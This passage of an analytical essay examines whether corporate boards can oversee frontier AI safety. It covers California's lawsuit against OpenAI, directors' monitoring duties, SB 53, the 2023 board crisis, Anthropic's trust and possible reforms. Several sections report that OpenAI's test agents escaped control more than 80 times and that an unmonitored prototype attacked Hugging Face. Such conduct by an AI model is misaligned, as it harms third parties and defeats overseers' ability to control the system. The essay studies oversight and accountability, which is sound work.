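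California mainly accuses OpenAI of endangering and misleading the public. It alleges that OpenAI tested models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, despite knowing the models were dangerous, and that this made the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable". It also alleges that OpenAI promised the public secure testing and robust monitoring while failing to follow its own internal policies.

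California did not sue for breach of the restructuring agreements. Neither law named on the complaint's first page concerns those agreements, and the complaint's introduction doesn't mention them, the Safety and Security Committee or either board. The state may still use the memorandum as evidence of what OpenAI had promised. But to prove a breach of the approval right, it would have to show what the committee knew and decided, whereas it can make its nuisance case mostly from the agents' conduct and the warnings that staff missed.

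According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27 incidents. No public record shows which figure, if any, the committee received.

California is asking for court orders to end the alleged practices, restitution, the surrender of any resulting profits, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law. If a judge counted only 80 violations, the two defendants would owe a total of $400,000. They would owe far more if the judge counted a separate violation for every customer who saw a misleading statement about safety. The orders matter more than the penalties, because a court could require OpenAI to monitor its tests and punish it for contempt if it didn't.

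In response to California's lawsuit, OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to deal with the problem since July (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said the lawsuit appeared to single OpenAI out for a challenge every major AI lab had identified, and that the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office.

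The state disputes the last point, accusing OpenAI of stonewalling and of answering its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI had less than seven weeks between the September subpoena and the lawsuit, which isn't long for a large request. But if the state is even roughly right, that is a bad sign for the memorandum, because California's meetings and reviews depend on OpenAI volunteering information. Pusateri's point about other labs is fair but doesn't excuse OpenAI.

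### The duty to monitor

Directors can also be personally liable for failing to watch for danger. The leading case in Delaware is *Caremark* (1996), about a health care company that had paid roughly $250 million to settle allegations of illegal payments to doctors. The court held that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that brings important information to them. It also called such a claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win on.

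Delaware's Supreme Court later held that a plaintiff can succeed by showing either that the directors completely failed to create any reporting system, or that they had one and consciously ignored its reports. In both cases the directors must have acted in bad faith, not just been careless or wrong about a risk.

*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) made the first route somewhat easier. Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Its managers had seen positive tests for listeria. The complaint alleged that the board had no food safety committee, no regular discussions of food safety and no rule requiring managers to report such problems. The company argued that it followed food regulations and that its managers gave the board general updates. The court let the case proceed. It reasoned that food safety was "mission critical" for a company that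 made only ice cream, and that the directors needed their own system for monitoring it.

Losing control of its models is at least as central a risk for OpenAI. The Hugging Face case is also fairly similar, because staff saw warning signs for weeks and there is no public evidence that the warnings reached the directors. In 2021 a Delaware court allowed a similar case against Boeing's directors over two 737 MAX crashes to proceed, and it settled for $237.5 million.

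A claim against OpenAI's directors would still probably fail. Unlike Blue Bell, OpenAI has a safety committee, a chair with a right to the PBC board's papers, and at least some briefings, so it would be very hard to argue that the directors made no effort. The second route requires proof that the directors knew about the warnings and ignored them, and directors who were never told have a good defence. A plaintiff's best argument might be the narrower one that the directors never required managers to report serious incidents during training and testing. If the committee has such a rule, its minutes should record it.

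In a 2023 case about McDonald's, the Delaware Court of Chancery held that the duty also applies to officers, who must monitor their own areas and report serious warning signs upwards. Executives who were warned about unmonitored tests and kept the warning from the board could therefore face a greater risk of liability than the directors, though they too would be liable only if they had acted in bad faith.

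### When stockholders can sue

The nonprofit has no stockholders, so in practice Delaware's attorney general would have to bring a claim against the committee's members for failing to monitor. The PBC's stockholders can sue its directors on the company's behalf, and any damages normally go to the company.

Delaware lets shareholders sue directors for failing to balance profit against the public benefit only if the plaintiffs together own at least 2% of the shares. If the company is listed on a stock exchange, shares worth $2 million are enough. People who might benefit from the company's mission but own no shares cannot sue.

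If the nonprofit's stake of about 22% is worth close to $200 billion, the 2% stake in OpenAI needed to sue is worth roughly $18 billion. Microsoft and the nonprofit each hold far more than that, but few others could. If OpenAI listed its shares on a stock exchange, the threshold would fall to about $2 million, and many investment funds could then sue.

That might not help the mission much. Most investors who sue want a higher share price, and some might complain that the directors cared too little about profit. Under the mission-only rule, that complaint should fail if the decision concerned safety or security. It is unclear whether the 2% minimum also applies to a suit for breach of that rule, since the rule replaces balancing instead of requiring it. A *Caremark* claim probably doesn't require a 2% stake, so an employee with a few shares might be able to bring one.

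### SB 53 and OpenAI's second framework

SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. If a developer breaks its framework, only the California Attorney General can sue for the civil penalty, which is up to $1 million per violation, depending on how serious it is. That sum is trivial for OpenAI, but a court's finding that it had broken its own safety rules would be embarrassing. The state might also be able to use the breach in an Unfair Competition Law case and ask for an injunction.

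The first public accusation concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI released in February 2026 and Altman described as the company's first model to reach High for cybersecurity. Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed OpenAI had broken SB 53 by not following its own safety commitments. There is no public sign that California has sought a penalty over the model.

On 28 May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* and designated it as the framework that SB 53 requires. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach and includes practices that go beyond the law. The promises about the board are mostly in the document without the statutory penalty:

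| Subject | Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing decisions about a model | The Safety and Security Committee | No role for the committee; an Irish subsidiary's board oversees risk for EU purposes |
| Reversing decisions | The board | Not mentioned |
| Reports to directors | The committee can require them | Not mentioned |
| Changes to the document | The standard decision process | The legal department runs the process; the committee and the Irish board see material changes |
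| Penalty under SB 53 for a breach | Probably none | Up to $1 million per violation |

OpenAI assigns "systemic risk oversight" in Europe to the directors of OpenAI Ireland Limited, which provides its models there. For the United States, it names only a company, OpenAI OpCo LLC, as responsible for complying with SB 53. Read literally, the legally binding document gives a subsidiary's board a clearer job than the committee meant to oversee safety across all of OpenAI.

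California could argue that the board's powers are part of the binding framework because OpenAI refers readers to the appendix of the Preparedness Framework that describes them. The argument seems weak, because OpenAI can refer readers to an appendix without promising to comply with it.

Not For Private Gain listed other commitments that OpenAI left out or weakened in the newer Frontier Governance Framework. The framework does not require OpenAI to halt development when a model reaches the Critical level, and it applies largely to models that OpenAI has released to outsiders. The group called it a "watered-down version" and saw it as a reason to doubt OpenAI's commitment to the rest.

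A more charitable explanation is that a company facing fines for breaking its own rules has an incentive to promise only what the law demands, and OpenAI could have withdrawn its more ambitious promises altogether. Either way, if Altman released a model without telling the committee, he might violate the Preparedness Framework and the approval right, but SB 53 would probably not penalise OpenAI for bypassing the committee.

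After the break-in, OpenAI wrote to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, in favour of adding shutdown controls and independent audits to the state law SB 53, according to *OpenAI Report Card*. Audits could give directors evidence that doesn't come from management, provided the auditors have to report to the board.

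## Can a company board credibly oversee frontier AI safety?

A company board can probably oversee AI safety well enough when managers cooperate. It is much less certain that a board can stop something that managers, staff and investors all badly want. Some people who have studied OpenAI think no board could. Others blame the company's structure, or the particular directors who held power in 2023.

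### The exchange in *The Economist*

Toner and McCauley made the pessimistic case in *The Economist* on 26 May 2024, six months after they left the board. They argued that self-governance cannot reliably withstand profit incentives. The argument needs three premises:

1. A safe decision will sometimes cost an AI company a lot of money.
2. The people who would lose that money include the executives, employees and investors on whom the board depends.
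3. Nobody outside the company can make those people accept the board's decision.

If all three premises are true, a board will tend to give way when its oversight matters most, and governments will have to step in. The first is plausible, though outsiders don't know how much OpenAI's delays have hurt it. The crisis of November 2023 supports the second. The third was nearly true in May 2024 but is weaker now, because two attorneys general can enforce the restructuring agreements.

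Toner and McCauley also thought that events since their departure were a bad sign for OpenAI's experiment in self-governance, Reuters reported. They pointed to Altman's return to the board and the loss of senior safety staff. These events are stronger evidence about OpenAI than about boards in general.

OpenAI announced its Safety and Security Committee two days after Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley's article appeared. Two days after that, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers defended Altman in a reply but agreed that AI requires effective regulation, so the two sides were partly arguing about different things. Whether Altman was candid does not settle whether a board can oversee AI safety, because a later chief executive might not be candid, and a better board might have coped even if Altman had deceived the directors.

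### Is the board too weak or too powerful?

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales call their theory of how companies lose their social purpose "amoral drift". Suppose a bidder offers a high price for a company because it plans to make the company dirtier and more profitable. Many small shareholders may prefer the company clean, but each knows that one vote won't decide the outcome, so they sell. Directors who want to keep control expect this and make the company dirtier themselves. The usual remedy is to take power away from shareholders, as OpenAI did by putting a nonprofit in charge.

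*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, argues that OpenAI guarded against the wrong people. Its employees and Microsoft had a share in future profits, as stockholders do, but they also supplied labour and computing power that the company could not replace. The chapter calls them "superstakeholders". Their stakes were quickly gaining value, and an employee share sale that closed in February 2024 valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. Equity gives employees a reason to favour risk, whereas a salary alone gives them some reason to prefer a cautious employer that will still exist in ten years.

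The chapter concludes that drift may be inevitable. OpenAI's December 2024 plan, which would have ended the nonprofit's control, fits that prediction well. But OpenAI dropped the plan after talks with the attorneys general, so outsiders can apparently stop the drift. That supports Toner and McCauley's call for regulation more than confidence in boards.

In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026), Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, and Idan Reiter, a doctoral candidate there, agree that directors like OpenAI's may do too little, but argue that they may also do too much. They call these directors "agents without principals". Nobody can measure "benefit to humanity" well enough to reward directors for achieving it, and investors cannot replace directors who get it wrong.

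Their main example is the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought it in 2000, it accepted an independent board that chose its own members and protected the brand's social mission. In July 2021 the board announced, over Unilever's objections, that it would not renew the licence of the company that sold its ice cream in Israel. The decision hurt Unilever, leading to counter-boycotts, divestment by several US states and lawsuits. It also failed to achieve what the board wanted, because in 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli company what it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently.

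Fried and Reiter think the same thing happened at OpenAI in 2023. The directors nearly wiped out the investors, Altman stayed, and safety-minded researchers such as Sutskever and Murati eventually left. Murati is an awkward example because she had wanted Altman to remain chief executive. More importantly, the dismissal backfired because the directors lost. The board seems to have had too little power to enforce its decision, rather than too much, which is roughly what the *Harvard Law Review* chapter describes. Fried and Reiter acknowledge that they have only two cases.

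Their point about competition is more persuasive. If one company's board gives up a profitable but dangerous product, companies without such boards will rush to sell it. Even a perfect board at OpenAI would therefore only partly protect the public.

Other scholars are more hopeful about corporate law and design. Gadinis (2026), in *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law*, argues that corporate governance already regulates AI. McDonnell and Rozenshtein (2024), in *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance*, see both promise and limits in the attempt to remove Altman. The *Harvard Law Review* chapter also summarises some research on foundation-owned businesses. These businesses do fairly well financially, and keeping the foundation's directors separate from the company's managers seems to help protect the mission.

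OpenAI's nonprofit is poorly separated from its PBC, because nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors also sit on the PBC's board. The comparison with foundation-owned companies may not give optimists much support either. Fried and Reiter point out that Bosch, a well-known example, has no outside investors, and that the foundation behind the drug company Novo Nordisk has aims that fit well with profit. Neither has to give up other people's money for the sake of safety, as OpenAI's directors might have to.

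### Schizer's testimony

David Schizer, a former Columbia dean who testified for Musk in 2026, judged OpenAI by customary nonprofit practices. Piedmont Exedra reported that he estimated Musk's lawyers had paid him $300,000 to $375,000 by then. He had never been an expert witness before, but he had run a nonprofit with more than a thousand employees.

Schizer relied on an account of events that Musk's lawyer expected to prove, and did not himself investigate what had happened at OpenAI. Assuming the account was true, he said OpenAI had departed from customary practice in several key areas. One was Altman's alleged failure to give the board complete and reliable information, which Schizer considered unacceptable.

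OpenAI's expert in Musk's lawsuit was Daniel Hemel of New York University. According to Compass Lexecon (2026), a consultancy that worked for OpenAI on the case, he assessed whether OpenAI's restructurings and its partnership with Microsoft followed the customs of large American charities, and he answered an opposing expert on the subject. The jury did not have to choose between the experts because it found unanimously, after deliberating for less than two hours, that Musk had sued too late.

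On cross-examination, a defence lawyer suggested that Schizer was unqualified because he knew nothing about AI. Schizer replied that he didn't need to know about AI to evaluate a nonprofit board's responsibilities. He is right when the issue is a chief executive's honesty, which matters as much at a hospital or a museum as at an AI company. His answer is less convincing on safety, because a board could follow every custom he described and still fail to understand a model's test results.

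His standard also doesn't solve the hardest problem, which is making a board's decision last. The old directors largely did what he recommends. They concluded that the chief executive was keeping information from them and dismissed him, but he returned five days later.

### Would any board have lost in November 2023?

The reversal may have happened because the directors depended on staff and capital, which would have defeated any board, or because this board handled the dismissal badly. Some witnesses at the trial blamed bad legal advice. Atkins (2026) reported in *OpenAI Ouster About Governance, Not Bad Counsel, Pros Say* that experts thought poor governance was the more likely cause.

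Marcus defended the old directors by pointing out that they restored Altman rather than let the company dissolve, which he took as a sign of good faith. Their decision is also good evidence that preparation would not have saved them. Directors who care whether the company survives will probably give in to a credible threat of mass resignation, while any who don't care may win but will have no staff left to oversee.

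Staff might not make the same threat over a delayed product, though. Several kinds of evidence would help to separate the explanations:

- A dismissal by a prepared board. Suppose directors at OpenAI or a competitor removed a popular chief executive after publishing their evidence and finding a willing successor. If the staff stayed, bad handling would look like the main problem in 2023. If the staff revolted anyway, dependence would.
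- An expensive halt. The two formal delays that Zico Kolter described fit both explanations as long as their cost is unknown. A halt of several months over Altman's objection, while a competitor launched, would tell us much more.
- Messages from the weekend of the crisis. These might show whether employees signed the letter because the board gave no reasons, or because they feared for their shares and expected to end up at Microsoft anyway. Comparing signatories with non-signatories would be less useful, because 97% of the staff signed.
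- The behaviour of staff who have already sold their shares. If OpenAI lists on a stock exchange, many employees will be able to cash out. If they then became more willing to accept costly safety decisions, money was probably a large part of the problem.

Dependence still seems the better explanation for the failed dismissal, as Sutskever's change of sides suggests. There is very little evidence about whether a board could prevail in a dispute over a release. Toner and McCauley's conclusion may be right, but their own defeat is not enough to establish it.

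### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but it has a trust where OpenAI has a nonprofit. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with expertise in areas such as AI safety and national security, who are meant to be insulated from any financial interest in the company. They serve one-year terms and choose their successors. Their main power is to elect a majority of the company's directors.

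| | OpenAI's nonprofit | Anthropic's trust |
|---|---|---|
| Company directors it appoints | All | Four of seven |
| Power over a release | Its safety committee can halt one | None directly; it can only act through the directors it elects |
| Other vetoes | Changes to the mission, a sale of the company and several other actions | Changes to the company's public purpose and to the trust's own rights |
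| The company's directors on safety | Must consider only the mission | Balance the mission against stockholders' and others' interests |
| Whether investors can remove it | No | Yes, by a supermajority of unpublished size |
| Who can enforce its duties | Two attorneys general | The company and some large, long-standing stockholders |

*Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a LessWrong post, explains that the trust is entitled to advance notice of some important actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model. Notice would let the trust's directors object, but they would still have to win a vote.

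In early October 2026, the directors elected by Anthropic's trust could not count on winning a board vote. Jay Kreps, one of the four, had resigned in May and the trustees had not replaced him, leaving three directors elected by the trust and three by stockholders. If they split evenly, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, would break the tie unless he had a conflict of interest. The trust may also have been short of trustees, since Fried and Reiter could name only three as of January.

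Little is known about how the trust has used its power beyond electing directors. There is no public sign that it has removed a director or influenced the release of a model. Anthropic has avoided a public crisis like OpenAI's, but Fried and Reiter say they don't know why. It may be because the company is young, because its leaders get on with the trustees, or because the trustees are cautious, knowing that investors can remove them. Paul Christiano, who now sits on OpenAI's safety committee, was one of the first trustees and might be able to compare the two bodies from experience.

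Fried and Reiter call the investors' power to end the arrangement a "kill switch". They think it makes a destructive fight less likely, but admit that it also makes the trust less able to protect the public. They expect investors not to use it if humanity really is at risk. That may be too optimistic, because investors and trustees could sincerely disagree about whether humanity is at risk.

Anthropic filed to list its shares in October 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) shows that a company owned by the seven co-founders would get a single share with 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters, though not on the trust's directors. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded that the founders and employees together could overrule the trust. OpenAI's chief executive and staff had to threaten to leave to defeat the board, whereas Anthropic's could apparently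 do it with a vote.

This might matter less if the founders care more about safety than outside investors do. But it means the trust would depend on the founders' goodwill. Mowshowitz also thought the trust looked like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

OpenAI's design therefore seems better for stopping a particular model. The one clear advantage of Anthropic's design is that none of the trustees sits on the company's board, so they don't have to supervise themselves.

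### What AI companies could borrow from aviation

In a TED talk covered by OODA Loop, Toner suggested that AI companies set up incident reporting like that used for plane crashes. After a serious crash in the United States, an independent federal agency investigates the cause and publishes its findings. The directors of the airline and of its competitors can then learn what went wrong from people who don't work for the airline.

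OpenAI's directors had no independent investigator after the Hugging Face break-in. An investigator could have started with the first warnings in May and asked who had told the board about them.

But outside investigators do not make a board attentive. Boeing had both outside investigators and a specialised regulator, and its directors were still sued over how they had overseen safety before two fatal crashes. Aviation has also become safer by learning from many accidents. The loss of control that Christiano fears might leave no one able to learn from it, so AI companies would have to investigate near misses as carefully as aviation investigates accidents.

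### Which reforms would help?

A staff and budget for the safety committee would address the directors' lack of time and expertise. *Not For Private Gain* recommends full-time staff and outside consultants. The nonprofit might struggle to recruit these people, because anyone able to judge frontier models can earn equity by building them. Offering the committee's staff OpenAI shares would attract candidates but recreate the conflict of interest. *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024) argues that public-interest teams inside AI companies will be largely ineffective unless they are independent. This suggests that OpenAI's safety committee should hire its own staff and set their pay.

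Directors also need to know whether employees follow the company's safety rules, and an internal audit team that reports to them could check. For example, auditors could go through the tests of new models and report any that lacked the monitoring OpenAI now requires. The restructuring agreements bar Altman from the PBC's Audit & Risk Committee, so the team could report to directors without reporting to him. But auditors mostly look for violations of existing rules, so they could overlook the need for a new one. Before July 2026, they might have found nothing wrong with an unmonitored test, because OpenAI apparently had no general rule against it.

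Outside auditors would be less dependent on management. Toner wants them so that companies "aren't just grading their own homework". They could tell the directors when the company's experts were wrong, which internal auditors might be afraid to do. But a company can still influence the result if it chooses the auditors, pays them and decides what they see, so the committee should probably appoint them. There is also no agreed test for whether a frontier model is safe, whereas accountants can check a company's books against established rules. Giving outsiders access to a model also increases the risk that its secrets will leak.

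Requiring the committee's consent before release would solve the problem of timing. Management would have to defy a refusal openly, instead of launching before anyone objected. Kolter's testimony suggests that OpenAI may already do something like this for major models, so a written rule might add little burden. If it covered every update, however, directors would either delay harmless products or approve them unread. The rule would make more sense if it were limited to models rated High or Critical and extended to their training, since a rule covering only releases would not have applied to the prototype that attacked Hugging Face.

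A consent requirement is also a weak check if the directors want the same things as management. Tech Policy Press's *OpenAI Must Remain Accountable to the Public and Its Charitable Purpose* similarly called the nonprofit's consent rights during the restructuring necessary but "far from sufficient".

Publishing the committee's decisions would let outsiders judge its work, but detailed decisions could help attackers or competitors. Publication might also lead managers and directors to settle disagreements informally to avoid a formal delay that would make headlines. Not For Private Gain proposes a more modest step, in which the attorneys general would require the committee to record its reasoning on important safety decisions when it makes them. The public would learn less, but a regulator could check whether the directors had considered only the mission.

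None of these reforms would have stopped the staff revolt of November 2023. The *Harvard Law Review* chapter suggests giving staff more shares if the company meets safety goals and fewer if it has accidents. This addresses the right weakness, staff's financial incentives, but whoever measures safety will face pressure from every employee whose pay depends on the result. Share awards also typically pay out after about three years, and some dangers may take longer to appear.

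Government licensing, under which a company would need permission to train or release its most capable models, could bind every competitor in a country. That would reduce the worry that a cautious board just hands business to a reckless rival. It would also weaken the threat that defeated OpenAI's board, because staff could not have released a model by moving to Microsoft if a regulator had refused to license it. *Avoiding AI catastrophe is 'beyond corporate governance'* (Hinks, 2023) reports a Harvard expert's view that public governance of AI risk was inevitable, and the *Harvard Law Review* chapter similarly warns against relying on private arrangements if the threat is serious.

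Licensing has serious drawbacks too. The agency would need the same scarce experts as the companies, and slow decisions could delay useful products. Large companies could handle the process more easily than small ones. A national licence would not bind developers abroad, and Christiano believes that reducing the risk to an acceptable level would require both domestic and international coordination. The agency would also examine a company mainly when that company applied for permission. Between applications, someone inside the company would still have to notice an unmonitored test and have the authority to stop it.
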